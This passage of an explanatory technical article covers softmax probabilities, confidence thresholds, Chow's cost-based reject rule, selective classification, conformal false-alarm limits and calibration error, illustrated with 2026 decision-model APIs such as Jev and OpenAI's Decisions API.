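# Confidence thresholds, calibration and limits on returned probabilities as safeguards for deployed classifiers

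## What are softmax probabilities, and who sees them?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. A spam filter labels each email "spam" or "not spam", an image classifier may choose among a thousand kinds of object, and a language model can act as a classifier when a developer asks it to pick one label from a list. Most modern classifiers produce a probability for every class along with the label, and operators, the organisations that run the classifiers, use these probabilities as safeguards. An operator can set a confidence threshold, so that the system acts on its own only when the probability of its answer is high enough. It can calibrate the probabilities, which means adjusting them until, for example, answers given a probability of 90% are right about 90% of the time. It can also limit which probabilities outsiders see, since they contain information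 about the model and its training data. These safeguards have drawbacks for honest users. A threshold sends some correct answers to slow human review, and a provider that withholds probabilities to hinder attackers also withholds them from paying customers.

### From input to label

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as the pixels of a photograph or the words of a message, and computes one raw score for each class. These raw scores are the logits. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and a higher one means that the network favours that class more. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one. For a classifier with K classes and logits z₁ to z_K, the probability of class i is

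p_i = exp(z_i) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K)]

where exp(z) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power z. John S. Bridle gave the function its name in 1989, because it is a smooth version of the rule "take the maximum".

Suppose a company sorts customers' messages into "billing", "technical" and "sales", and its classifier gives one message the logits 4, 2 and 1. The exponentials are 54.60, 7.39 and 2.72, and their sum is 64.71. Dividing each by the sum gives about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 (they don't add up to exactly 1 because of rounding). The classifier's label is the class with the largest value, here "billing". That value, 0.84, is the top probability, which engineers often call the model's confidence.

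Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 10 to all three logits multiplies every exponential by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change. The difference between two logits equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Anyone who has all three probabilities can therefore recover the logits, except for a constant added to all of them.

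Stretching the gaps between logits does change the probabilities. Logits of 8, 4 and 2 keep the classes in the same order but raise the top probability to 0.98, while logits of 2, 1 and 0.5 lower it to 0.63. Two classifiers can therefore agree on every label but give very different probabilities. A top probability of 0.84 does not by itself show that the classifier is right 84% of the time, which can only be checked against known answers. Softmax also divides all the probability among the listed classes, whatever the input, so a job application that lands in the customer-service queue still gets three probabilities that sum to one.

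With two classes, one number is enough, since the other is whatever remains. A yes/no classifier usually reports only the probability of "yes".

Large language models also apply softmax, but to a much longer list of logits, one for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the model's vocabulary. At each step, softmax turns these logits into the probability of each token coming next. A developer who asks for a yes-or-no answer can take the probabilities of the tokens "yes" and "no", rescale them to sum to one, and use the model as a classifier. Language model interfaces generally report the natural logarithm of each probability, or "logprob", so a probability of 0.84 appears as −0.17.

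### The operator and the caller

A running classifier's telemetry is the set of numbers it produces about its own answers. The operator sees these numbers inside the service. A caller is anyone who sends inputs through a prediction API, an interface that accepts inputs from outside and returns the classifier's answers. Callers see only what the API returns.

Operators mostly use the probabilities for a confidence gate, a rule that acts on an answer if its top probability reaches a threshold and otherwise refuses or asks for review. *Jev by TypeSafe AI in Workflow Orchestration and Process Intelligence* (Waehner, 2026) describes a workflow that proceeds on high-confidence answers, hands medium ones to a large language model and low ones to a person, and logs every decision. A vice-president of the document-storage company Box outlines a simpler arrangement in *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally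 Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an item on the news site Newsroom America. Box classifies business documents with a model that OpenAI hosts, routes them automatically and sends lower-confidence cases to reviewers. The company reports that route selection became about five times faster with no loss of accuracy, but its test covered 30 certificates of insurance, too few to tell how often such a gate lets a wrong answer through. The stakes are higher at Datadog, a software-monitoring firm, where engineers use the same OpenAI service to score the risk of commands written by AI agents, before a machine executes them.

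A gate determines what the operator does with an answer but doesn't hide anything from the caller. That takes a disclosure limit, which still lets the operator use the full numbers. A bank could gate card payments on a fraud score with many decimal places and tell the shop only "approved" or "declined". Another service might return every probability to its callers and have no gate.

Hosted models complicate this division because one company can be both a caller and an operator. Box calls OpenAI's API and operates its own document service. It needs the probabilities to run its gate, but its customers don't need to see them. If OpenAI stopped returning the probabilities to protect its model, Box would lose the input to its safeguard.

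What the operator wants to protect falls under three heads:

- **Correct actions.** A wrong label can pay a false claim or run a harmful command. Some wrong labels are honest errors, and others come from people who have altered an input on purpose.
- **The model.** Training it cost money, and a rival can send it many inputs and use the answers to build a copy. This is model extraction, and the copy is a surrogate.
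- **The people in the training data.** An outsider may try to work out whether a given person's record was among the training examples, which is membership inference. If the examples were all patients of one clinic, a correct guess reveals that the person was a patient there.

The only purpose of a confidence threshold is to keep the system from acting on wrong predictions. A limit on returned probabilities mainly protects the model and the people in its training data. It can also help prevent wrong actions, because an attacker can use the probabilities to guide a search for inputs that the classifier gets wrong.

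### What an attacker can see

An attacker using a prediction API has the same access as any other caller. They can choose inputs and read answers, but they cannot see the model's internals. How much information each answer reveals depends on the API.

The attacker in the customer-service example would see "billing 0.84, technical 0.11, sales 0.04" if given the full probability vector. The data company Snowflake gives callers this vector for a classifier named Snowflake Decision. A sample answer in Snowflake's *Cortex AI Functions* lists the probabilities that a document is an invoice, a contract or a receipt, with 0.996398485837644 for "invoice". If a softmax produced these probabilities, the caller can calculate that the logit for "invoice" was 6.06 higher than the logit for "receipt".

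Some APIs return only the top few probabilities. Language model APIs usually do this because the full vector would cover many thousands of tokens. Callers of nexos.ai's *gateway api* can request up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, with their log probabilities, and OpenAI's response format has fields for the same purpose. For a classifier with three classes, a limit of 20 hides none of the class probabilities if all three label tokens are among the 20.

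With label-only access, the caller receives a label such as "billing" but no probability. Developers who use OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as a classifier are in this position because the model, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, does not support log probabilities, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). An attacker can still trace the boundary between two classes by changing an input little by little and noting where the label flips, though this takes many more queries than it would with probabilities.

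The number of decimal places matters too. Snowflake's sample figure has fifteen. In *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0*, Willison (2026) sent OpenAI's Decisions API a photograph of two pelicans with the question "Does this image contain any mammals?", and the API returned a probability of 0.0. A softmax never reaches zero in exact arithmetic, so if this answer came from a softmax, some step between the model and the screen probably rounded it.

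### False alarms, missed cases and AUROC

A gate can fail by stopping inputs it should let through, or by letting through inputs it should stop. The table shows how to count both kinds of failure for a gate that receives 1,000 ordinary inputs and 50 attacks that have fooled the classifier.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | The gate stops an ordinary input. The share of ordinary inputs that it stops is the clean alarm rate. | It stops 20 of 1,000: a clean alarm rate of 2% |
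| Missed case | The gate lets a successful attack or an error through. The share that it lets through is the missed share. | It lets 15 of 50 through: a missed share of 30% |
| AUROC | The chance that a score ranks a random bad case above a random good one. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking 1. | At 0.9, the bad case ranks higher in nine of ten random pairs |

The clean alarm rate counts every ordinary input that the gate stops, including those that the classifier mislabeled, so some of these "false" alarms are useful. The rate is still a fair measure of workload. A service with a million ordinary inputs a day and a clean alarm rate of 2% needs people to review 20,000 inputs a day.

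Both rates depend on the threshold, whereas AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends only on the order in which a score ranks the cases. The curve plots the share of bad cases caught against the share of good cases stopped at every possible threshold. A confidence gate ranks inputs with lower top probabilities as more suspicious.

A classifier can rank cases perfectly and still be useless as a gate if its threshold is badly chosen. *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Saha and Husain, 2026) gives the example of a hypothetical model that checks records for failures and scores every failure 0.40 and every sound record 0.10. Its AUROC is 1. A threshold of 0.30 separates the two groups without a mistake, but a threshold of 0.50 catches no failures at all. A high AUROC can also mislead because it averages over all thresholds, including those that would stop half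 of all ordinary traffic. An operator who can tolerate false alarms on only 1% of clean traffic cares only about the share of bad cases missed at that one setting.

### The decision models of autumn 2026

In autumn 2026, companies began offering probabilities of this kind as a product in themselves. Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026) dates the launch of TypeSafe AI's decision model, Jev, to 15 September. A decision model is a hosted model that answers a fixed question with an option and probabilities, and writes no text. OpenAI's Decisions API, which runs on the model GPT-6 Luna, followed as a beta on 6 October and became generally available on 22 October. Saha and Husain also list Perplexity's Decider, Liquid's d1 and Cloudflare's Clef. *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model* (Smith, 2026) presents Microsoft's model, Microsoft-Decision-1, as a direct rival to Jev. Snowflake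 has its own model in public preview.

The interfaces of Jev, OpenAI and Snowflake resemble one another closely. A developer sends some material to judge, which TypeSafe and Snowflake call the "state", and a set of typed questions about it. OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) describes these as questions with "bounded answers". They come in three types:

- **A yes/no question** asks whether a statement is true and returns one probability. OpenAI's name for it is "predicate", and TypeSafe's is "Noul".
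- **A choice** asks for one option from the developer's list. Jev returns the option, a probability for every option and a separate confidence value.
- **A score** asks for a level on an ordered scale. Jev again returns probabilities and a confidence value along with the score.

Jevals put one support ticket, from a customer whose payouts kept failing, through all three types. Jev chose "billing" as the right team with a probability of 0.97. It gave a probability of 0.89 that the customer needed a reply the same day and 0.07 that the customer wanted a refund. On a four-level scale of annoyance, it chose "Frustrated" with a probability of 0.66, and the expected level was 2.34. The expected level is an average weighted by probability. If "Calm" is level 0 and the remaining 0.34 was all on "Angry", level 3, the calculation is 0.66 × 2 + 0.34 × 3 = 2.34.

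OpenAI accepts text, images and structured data, and up to 400 questions in one request. It charges 10 cents per million input tokens, and TypeSafe charges 4.2 cents. Neither charges for output. Sending 10,000 queries of 100 tokens each therefore costs 10 cents or less, and this low price helps someone probing the model as much as a customer with a large backlog of documents.

It is less clear how Jev produces its probabilities. Botmonster Tech's *The Jev model writes no text and TypeSafe won't say how* (2026) reported on 20 September that TypeSafe had published no model card (a developer's description of a model's training and limits), weights or benchmark scores. Without these, outsiders could not check whether the probabilities come straight from a softmax or from some later adjustment.

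A classifier's "confidence" can differ from the probability of its top answer. Snowflake's sample answer gives "invoice" a probability of 0.996 and a confidence of 0.976, and Snowflake warns that the two are "not interchangeable", since confidence reflects the distribution across all the options. The sample confidence matches 1 − H/ln 3 to at least eight decimal places. Here H is the entropy of the three probabilities, the sum of −p ln p, which measures how evenly the distribution spreads its weight, and ln 3 is the highest entropy that three options allow. The same formula gives the customer-service example, with its top probability of 0.84, a confidence of 0.52. A threshold of 0.80 would therefore accept that answer if applied to the probability but reject it if applied to the confidence.

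Providers give more advice on how to use thresholds than on what values to set. TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* tells developers to have their code use the confidence value to decide whether and how to act, but gives no figure. It also advises them to split a broad question into narrow ones and combine the answers with their own formula, which leaves them with several probabilities to set thresholds for. Snowflake suggests sending results to automatic action, human review or a fallback, and leaves the cut-off to the customer's application. One of its examples adds a "none" option for requests that no listed tool can handle, so that softmax can assign probability to that option instead of dividing it among wrong answers. Filcik (2026), at Microsoft, recommends in *From extraction to action* using confidence values for each extracted field, together with calibration, to decide which documents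 people should review first.

Developers who don't choose a threshold get a default one. Saha and Husain tried six decision models on 100 records of an apartment-leasing agent's work, and report that the APIs use a default threshold of 0.50 to turn a failure score into a verdict. They found people using that default without checking whether it suited the task.

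## How is a confidence threshold chosen?

A default threshold of 0.50 ignores how much harm a mistake does and how much work it takes for a person to check an answer. An operator who can estimate both on the same scale can calculate a better threshold using a rule from *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970). An operator who can't estimate the harm from mistakes can set a limit on the error rate or on false alarms, and use past examples to find a threshold that stays within it.

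### The cost rule

In Chow's model, a system can either act on the classifier's top label or "reject" the input, which in a deployed service usually means sending it to a person. Acting costs nothing if the label is right and an amount E if it is wrong. A review always costs R. If the label has a probability p of being right, acting costs (1 − p) × E on average. The best strategy, as *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* summarises Chow's result, is to abstain when this expected cost is higher than the cost of rejecting. The system should therefore act when

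(1 − p) × E ≤ R

which is the same as

p ≥ 1 − R/E

If a review costs $2 and an error costs $40, the threshold is 1 − 2/40, or 0.95. The customer-service message with a top probability of 0.84 should go to a person, because acting on it would cost 0.16 × $40 = $6.40 on average. An answer with a probability of 0.97 has an expected cost of $1.20, less than the cost of a review, so the system should act on it.

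The threshold depends only on the ratio of the cost of a review to the cost of an error. If reviews are expensive compared with errors, the threshold can fall so low that no prediction is sent for review. With two classes, this happens once a review costs half as much as an error, because the top softmax probability is never below 0.5.

When some errors cost more than others, the operator has to compare the expected cost of each possible action. Suppose a bank's threshold for approving payments is 0.95, and its classifier is 96% sure that a payment is legitimate. If approving a fraudulent payment loses $400, approval has an expected cost of $16 (4% of $400), so a $2 review is cheaper even though the classifier's confidence is above the threshold.

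The simple rule also assumes that reviewers are always right. If they mislabel 1% of the inputs they review, each review costs another $0.40 on average and the threshold drops to 0.94. This correction can be much larger when the reviewer is another model. *To Make, or to Buy* (Parikh, 2026) applies Chow's rule to a "decision hierarchy", by analogy with a computer's memory hierarchy. Parikh estimates that 400,000 short queries would cost $4.20 with Jev and $13 with GPT-5 nano, a small language model, so a second opinion from GPT-5 nano would cost about 0.003 cents. If an error costs one cent, the simple rule gives a threshold of 0.997 for Jev's answers. But if GPT-5 nano gets 5% of the inputs sent to it wrong, its mistakes add 0.05 cents to the average cost of a review, and the threshold drops to about 0.95.

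The price of running the classifier also affects which threshold is worth using. *Fast Models, Slow Evidence* (Li, 2026) describes a test in which the classifier Jev screened requests for harmful content, so that a language model reviewer didn't have to read the clearly harmless ones. With a threshold of 0.1, Jev sent 65.6% of requests to the reviewer and missed no more harmful requests than the reviewer would have missed alone. Li first calculated a saving of 23.9%, but this left out the price of the Jev calls, each of which cost a fifth as much as a review. Including them reduced the saving to 4.3%. With a threshold of 0.05, screening with Jev cost 4.7% more than sending everything to the reviewer.

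Chow's rule requires an accurate probability. If answers with a stated probability of 0.95 are right only 80% of the time, acting on one costs $8 on average instead of $2. A developer also cannot substitute the separate "confidence" value that some APIs return. When Parikh asked Jev how enthusiastic a restaurant review was, the most likely level had a probability of 0.51 but the confidence was 0.27. Li found that LAYA's confidence field differed from its top probability by 0.299 on average, compared with 0.010 for Jev. A developer who used LAYA's confidence field in the rule would send many answers to review unnecessarily.

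### Coverage and selective risk

Costs are often hard to estimate. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of an autopilot that can hand control back to the driver: it is hard to say what an unnecessary handover costs, compared with a wrong decision by the car. They describe a gate by two other quantities. Coverage is the share of inputs on which the system acts without review, and selective risk is the error rate among those inputs:

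coverage = inputs acted on / all inputs

selective risk = errors among inputs acted on / inputs acted on

The table gives both for an invented classifier that receives 1,000 inputs. It assigns a top probability of 0.99 to 600 of them, 0.97 to 250 and 0.80 to 150, and these probabilities are accurate. A review costs $2 and an error $40, as before.

| Gate | Coverage | Expected errors | Selective risk | Total cost |
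|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act on everything | 100% | 43.5 | 4.4% | $1,740 |
| Threshold 0.95 | 85% | 13.5 | 1.6% | $840 |
| Threshold 0.98 | 60% | 6 | 1.0% | $1,040 |
| Review everything | 0% | 0 | none | $2,000 |

Chow's threshold of 0.95 is the cheapest. Raising it to 0.98 makes the system more accurate when it acts, but the operator pays $500 for 250 more reviews and avoids only $300 worth of errors. These figures use no labelled examples. Chow showed that an operator with accurate probabilities can calculate the error rate from only the number of inputs the gate rejects at each threshold.

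The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every possible threshold. At 100% coverage, the selective risk is the classifier's ordinary error rate. As the threshold rises, coverage shrinks, and the risk falls if the classifier's mistakes tend to have lower scores than its correct answers. If the scores are unrelated to whether the answers are right, the curve is flat, and a gate creates work for reviewers without lowering the error rate on the answers it accepts.

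Geifman and El-Yaniv used these curves to compare two ways of scoring the answers of an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. One score was the top probability. The other, MC-dropout, measured how much the output varied when they ran the network several times with random parts switched off. At 60% coverage, the error rate was 10% with the top probability and more than 20% with MC-dropout. On two sets of smaller images, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the two scores did about equally well. Only the order of the scores affects the curve, so a top probability can work well in a gate even if it is badly calibrated.

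An operator still has to choose a point on the curve. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to do this: set a maximum selective risk and get as much coverage as possible, or set a minimum coverage and get the risk as low as possible. A minimum coverage suits a service with a fixed number of reviewers. If they can check 2,000 of the 40,000 inputs that arrive each day, coverage has to be at least 95%, and the operator can place the threshold so that 5% of recent inputs fall below it. Placing the threshold this way doesn't require labelled examples, but measuring the error rate does.

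### Guaranteeing an error rate

A maximum selective risk is harder to enforce, because the operator can measure the risk only on a sample. If an operator tries many thresholds and keeps the one with the fewest errors, part of its success is probably luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method allows for this. It takes a trained classifier, a set of m labelled examples, a target error rate and a small number δ, which is the chance of failure that the operator will accept. It then searches for a threshold:

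1. Sort the examples by top probability and try the value in the middle of the list as the threshold.
2. Count the n examples at or above the threshold and the k mistakes among them.
3. Use n and k to calculate an upper bound, b, on the true error rate at that threshold.
4. If b is below the target, try a lower threshold to gain coverage. Otherwise try a higher one. Each attempt halves the part of the list that remains, so the search takes about log₂ m steps.

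The bound b is the solution of

Σ_{j=0}^{k} C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ / ⌈log₂ m⌉

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The left side is the chance of seeing k or fewer mistakes in n answers if the true error rate is b. The method divides δ by the number of steps because a lucky result at any one of them could mislead the search.

With 1,000 labelled examples and a δ of 5%, the search has ten steps, so each gets 0.5%. If 600 examples pass a threshold and six of them are wrong, the observed error rate is 1%, but the bound on the true error rate is about 2.6%. To get a bound below 1%, the operator would need at least 528 accepted examples with no errors.

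Geifman and El-Yaniv tried the method with a δ of 0.1%, using about 5,000 labelled images for each CIFAR set and 25,000 for ImageNet. The table shows the coverage they reached on separate test images.

| Target error rate | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | ImageNet (1,000 classes, ResNet-50 network) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 84.7% | 21.3% | 25.9% |
| 5% | 96.0% | 44.5% | 48.8% |
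| 10% | no gate needed | 59.5% | 65.0% |

The error rate on the test images stayed within the calculated bound in every case. Coverage depended heavily on the classifier's accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network was right on 93.5% of images when it rejected none, so a 2% error limit required rejecting about one image in seven. On ImageNet, the same limit required rejecting about three in four.

The guarantee requires the labelled examples to be independent draws from the same distribution as the classifier's future inputs. The classifier must also stay fixed, so the operator can't use these examples to train it. The guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the scores, but if they rank answers badly, the final bound can be far from the target, so an operator should check the bound before relying on the threshold. The method also counts all errors equally and limits only their overall rate, so a gate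 with a selective risk of 2% could still be wrong on 20% of the answers in a rare class.

A company's records may already contain labelled examples. Levin (2026) suggests in *Jev-Style Decision Models in MySQL with vsql-ai* that a support service could use its record of which team resolved each ticket. He advises checking that the record is correct and answers the question put to the model. A ticket that the billing team resolved may have been a technical problem sent to billing by mistake. Published datasets have similar problems. When Li had a language model relabel 540 requests as safe or unsafe according to a written policy, the new labels matched the original ones only 72.8% of the time.

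### Setting a false alarm rate

An operator may have few examples of attacks but plenty of ordinary traffic. It is then easier to limit the clean alarm rate, for example by letting the gate stop at most 5% of ordinary inputs. Split conformal prediction can find the threshold from clean inputs alone. "Split" means that the operator keeps these inputs separate from the classifier's training data.

The operator gives each of n clean inputs a suspicion score, such as 1 minus the top probability, and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. For a target alarm rate α, the threshold is the score at rank

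⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

With 100 clean scores and a target of 5%, the rank is 101 × 0.95 = 95.95, which rounds up to 96. The gate stops any new input that scores above the 96th-lowest clean score, which is the same as stopping any input whose top probability is below the fifth-lowest in the sample.

The formula uses n + 1 because it counts the new input along with the sample. If the new input is of the same kind as the 100 in the sample, its score is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the combined ranking. It sets off an alarm only if it lands in the top five, which has a chance of 5/101, or 4.95%. Using the 95th score as the threshold would raise the chance to 6/101, or 5.94%, which is over the limit. Very low alarm rates need larger samples. For a target of 1%, the operator needs at least 99 clean scores, because with fewer the formula gives a rank beyond the end of the list.

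The 5% is an average over all the samples the operator might have drawn. Any particular sample gives a threshold that is somewhat too strict or too loose, and it stays that way for as long as the operator uses it. With 100 clean scores, the true alarm rate will be between about 2% and 9% in nine samples out of ten (assuming no two scores are equal). With 1,000, the range narrows to 3.9% to 6.2%. A cautious operator with only 100 scores could use the 99th as the threshold instead of the 96th. This gives a 96% chance that the true alarm rate is no more than 5%, but the gate will catch fewer bad inputs.

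Li found the same kind of variation in tests with a limit on missed cases. For each task, Li chose a threshold that missed 5% of positive cases in a random half of the data, then applied it to the other half. Over 500 random splits, the typical missed share was close to 5%, but about half of the splits exceeded the limit. The 95th percentile of the missed share was 6% to 8% for a task with 800 positive cases, and 10% to 17% for tasks with 100 to 200. In an earlier version of the study, Li chose and tested the thresholds on the same data, which guarantees a result of 5%. Li recommends using several hundred positive cases or leaving a safety margin.

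The conformal guarantee covers only new inputs of the same kind as the clean sample. If that sample is mostly in English, far more than 5% of clean inputs in Spanish might set off alarms, and the false alarm rate can rise for all customers if the traffic changes. The guarantee also doesn't cover the share of attacks missed. A gate that stopped 5% of inputs at random would meet the target but let 95% of attacks through.

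### Good ranking, poor detection

A score with a high AUROC can still catch very few bad inputs at a low alarm rate. The table compares two invented scores on 1,000 clean inputs and 100 bad ones.

Score A puts 50 blurry but clean photographs at the top of its ranking, followed by all 100 bad inputs and then the other 950 clean inputs. Score B ranks 70 of the bad inputs above all the clean ones and scatters the other 30 at random among the clean inputs.

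| | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Bad inputs caught at a 2% clean alarm rate | 0 | about 71 |
| Bad inputs caught at a 10% clean alarm rate | 100 | about 73 |

At a clean alarm rate of 2%, a gate that uses score A stops 20 blurry photographs and nothing else. Score B has a lower AUROC but is much more useful at that rate. An operator who could review 10% of clean traffic would do better with A.

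This also happens with scores that aren't contrived. Suppose the scores for clean and bad inputs follow two bell curves of the same width, far enough apart to give an AUROC of 0.90. The gate then catches about 57% of bad inputs at a 5% false-alarm rate and only 30% at 1%. If 10 of every 10,000 inputs are bad, a 1% false-alarm rate produces about 100 false alarms for every three bad inputs caught.

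In one of Li's tests, Jev judged whether search passages were relevant to a question, so that a service could skip the language model call when they were not. Jev had an AUROC of 0.71. With the threshold set to drop no more than 5% of the answerable questions, the service avoided 20.2% of its language model calls. LAYA, with an AUROC of 0.61, avoided fewer than 8%. A perfect classifier could have avoided only 58%, because the other questions were answerable and needed the language model.

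Published evaluations often give results for a single setting, which may not match an operator's alarm rate or the consequences of its errors. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) reviewed papers from major machine learning conferences and found that most used one fixed threshold or "top-K" measures, which cover only the K highest-scoring cases. They argue for evaluating forecasts across a range of thresholds and base rates (the shares of cases that are positive), because different users need different settings.

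### Tuning decision models on 100 agent traces

In October 2026, Saha and Husain compared the default threshold of 0.50 with thresholds tuned to the task, using the 100 records (traces) of an apartment-leasing agent described earlier. People had marked each trace as a pass or a failure. Failures included botched bookings and cases the agent should have handed to a human. Six decision models gave each trace a probability of failure: Jev, Perplexity's Decider, Liquid's d1 and d1-ultra, Cloudflare's Clef Flash and OpenAI's Decisions API.

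Under Chow's rule, a trace is worth checking when its probability of failure exceeds the cost of a check divided by the cost of a missed failure. If a check costs $2 and a missed failure costs $40, the threshold is 2/40, or 0.05. The default threshold of 0.50 is right only when a check costs half as much as a missed failure.

Saha and Husain didn't assign costs. They measured precision, the share of flagged traces that really were failures, and recall, the share of failures that the model flagged. A lower threshold raises recall or leaves it unchanged, but usually adds false alarms and so reduces precision. They tuned each threshold to maximise the F1 score, which combines the two:

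F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is lower than the average of precision and recall when the two differ. A model with 80% precision and 80% recall scores 0.80, while one with 100% precision and 50% recall scores only 0.67. A model with a high F1 can still have precision or recall that is too low for the job, so Saha and Husain also set a minimum of 80% for each, as they would want for an automatic alert system. Decider, d1-ultra and OpenAI's model could reach both minimums at some threshold, but Jev, d1 and Clef Flash could not. OpenAI's model was the best at separating failures from passes.

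Saha and Husain recommend tuning the threshold with five-fold cross-validation. The developer divides the traces into five groups with similar shares of failures, chooses a threshold on four of them, and measures precision and recall on the fifth. This is repeated until each group has been the test group, so every threshold is tested on traces that weren't used to choose it. The developer can reuse saved scores, so tuning requires no new calls to the model. If no threshold meets the minimums for both precision and recall, Saha and Husain advise reporting that instead of lowering the minimums.

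Tuning the threshold helped d1 and Clef Flash more than it helped the three models that met the minimums, but neither reached 80% on both precision and recall at any threshold. A new threshold doesn't change the order in which a model ranks the traces, so it can improve the balance between precision and recall a good deal without making the model good enough to use.

With only 100 traces, the differences between models are uncertain. Each test group contained 20 traces. If 40 of the 100 were failures, a group would have about eight, and missing one more would lower its measured recall by 12.5 percentage points. A model that caught 32 of the 40 failures would just meet the 80% minimum for recall, but its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 90%, so it might fall below the minimum on the next 100 traces.

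## When does a stated probability match how often the classifier is right?

A classifier is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often its answers are right. Chow's cost rule depends on calibration. An operator can do without it by tuning a threshold on labelled examples, but that threshold has no meaning outside that task. Neural networks are often badly calibrated after training. An operator can usually correct most of the calibration error on ordinary inputs with one fitted parameter, but the correction can fail when the inputs change.

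### The top probability and the full vector

The usual definition covers only the top probability. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write it as

P(chosen label is right | top probability = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

Out of 100 answers with a top probability of 0.80, about 80 should be right.

A stricter definition covers every class. Among all inputs that receive the same vector of probabilities, the fraction belonging to each class should match that class's probability. Suppose 1,000 messages all get the probabilities from the customer-service example, about 0.84 for "billing", 0.11 for "technical" and 0.04 for "sales". If 844 of them concern billing, the top probability is calibrated, but the full vector also implies about 114 technical messages and 42 sales enquiries. If the other 156 messages are all sales enquiries, the vector is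 wrong. A simple confidence gate would still work as intended, but an operator who assigns a higher cost to a lost sale than to a delayed repair would get the wrong answer from the cost calculation.

A calibrated classifier can still be useless. If 60% of messages concern billing, a classifier that answers "billing, 0.60" to every message has a perfectly calibrated top probability, but no threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

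### Expected calibration error

The most common measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts labelled examples into bins by top probability, compares the average stated probability in each bin with the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) × |acc_m − conf_m|

Here n is the total number of examples. For bin m, n_m is the number of examples, acc_m is the share of right answers and conf_m is the average top probability. The table shows the formula applied to 1,000 invented answers.

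| Top probability | Answers | Average stated | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | 200 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 0.70 to 0.90 | 300 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Above 0.90 | 500 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.08 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.08. This classifier is overconfident in every bin, but the ECE doesn't show that because it uses only the size of each gap, not its direction.

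ECE depends on the choice of bins. Suppose 100 answers have a stated probability of 0.72 and 82 are right, while another 100 have a stated probability of 0.88 and 78 are right. In a single bin, the average stated probability and the share of right answers are both 0.80, so the gap is zero. In separate bins, each group has a gap of 0.10. Narrow bins have the opposite problem, because they contain few examples and gaps can arise by chance. If 20 answers each have a true 90% chance of being right, the share that is right will differ from 90% by about five percentage points on average. Binned ECE is therefore positive even for a perfectly calibrated model, as *V-ECE* (2026) points out. With unlimited data, binning instead understates the true error, according to a 2019 result cited in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020). *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026)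 notes that no method can reliably estimate this kind of error without assumptions about the data. Two ECE figures are comparable only if the evaluators used the same bins and similar numbers of examples.

A classifier can also be calibrated on average but not within each group. If it states 0.90 for every message and is right on 92% of the 900 in English but only 72% of the 100 in Spanish, its overall accuracy is 90% and its ECE is zero. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) found a large difference of this kind among language models used as content moderators. The models had to decide whether to flag each of about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks, half of them harmful. Llama-3.1-8B had an ECE of 0.368 overall, but 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on benign ones, because it flagged 85% of the benign content with high confidence. OLMo-2-7B had one of the lowest ECEs, 0.127, but missed 54% of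 the harmful items.

Multicalibration requires calibration within many subgroups as well as overall. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) describes a test for it. The developer trains a second model to predict which of the classifier's answers are wrong. If the second model predicts mistakes better than the classifier's own probabilities do, those probabilities are misleading on some kinds of input.

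### Why training can leave a network overconfident

Developers usually train classifiers by minimising log loss, which is −ln p, where p is the probability the classifier gives to the right class. In theory, this should produce calibrated probabilities. If a kind of input belongs to class A 80% of the time and to class B otherwise, stating 0.80 for A gives an average loss of 0.50. Stating 0.99 gives 0.93, because the loss is much larger when the input belongs to B.

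The trouble is that a large network can learn to label almost all its training examples correctly. From then on, training can keep lowering the loss simply by making the logits larger. If "billing" is the right label for the message with logits 4, 2 and 1, the loss is 0.17. Doubling the logits raises the top probability from 0.84 to 0.98 and cuts the loss to 0.02. On new messages, some of the network's labels are wrong. If the right label was "technical", the same doubling raises the loss from 2.17 to 4.02. The training examples contain almost no such mistakes, so nothing in training discourages the larger logits. (The difference in certainty between training examples and new ones can also help an outsider tell them apart.)

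Guo and colleagues observed this in a 110-layer image network trained on CIFAR-100. Late in training, its error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27%, but its log loss on the same images got worse because its probabilities became less reliable. They also found higher ECEs in deeper and wider networks and in those trained with less weight decay (a penalty on large weights), though they did not claim to have shown the cause.

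Overfitting may be only part of the explanation. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) cite theoretical work on simple models in which calibration moves in one direction and then reverses as the number of parameters grows. Bigger models are therefore not necessarily more overconfident, and recent measurements vary a good deal.

### Measurements on newer models

In 2017, Guo and colleagues reported expected calibration errors (ECEs) of between 4% and 10% for most of the networks they tested. On CIFAR-100, a 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for LeNet, a much less accurate five-layer design from the 1990s. For several years, the standard summary was that modern networks are overconfident.

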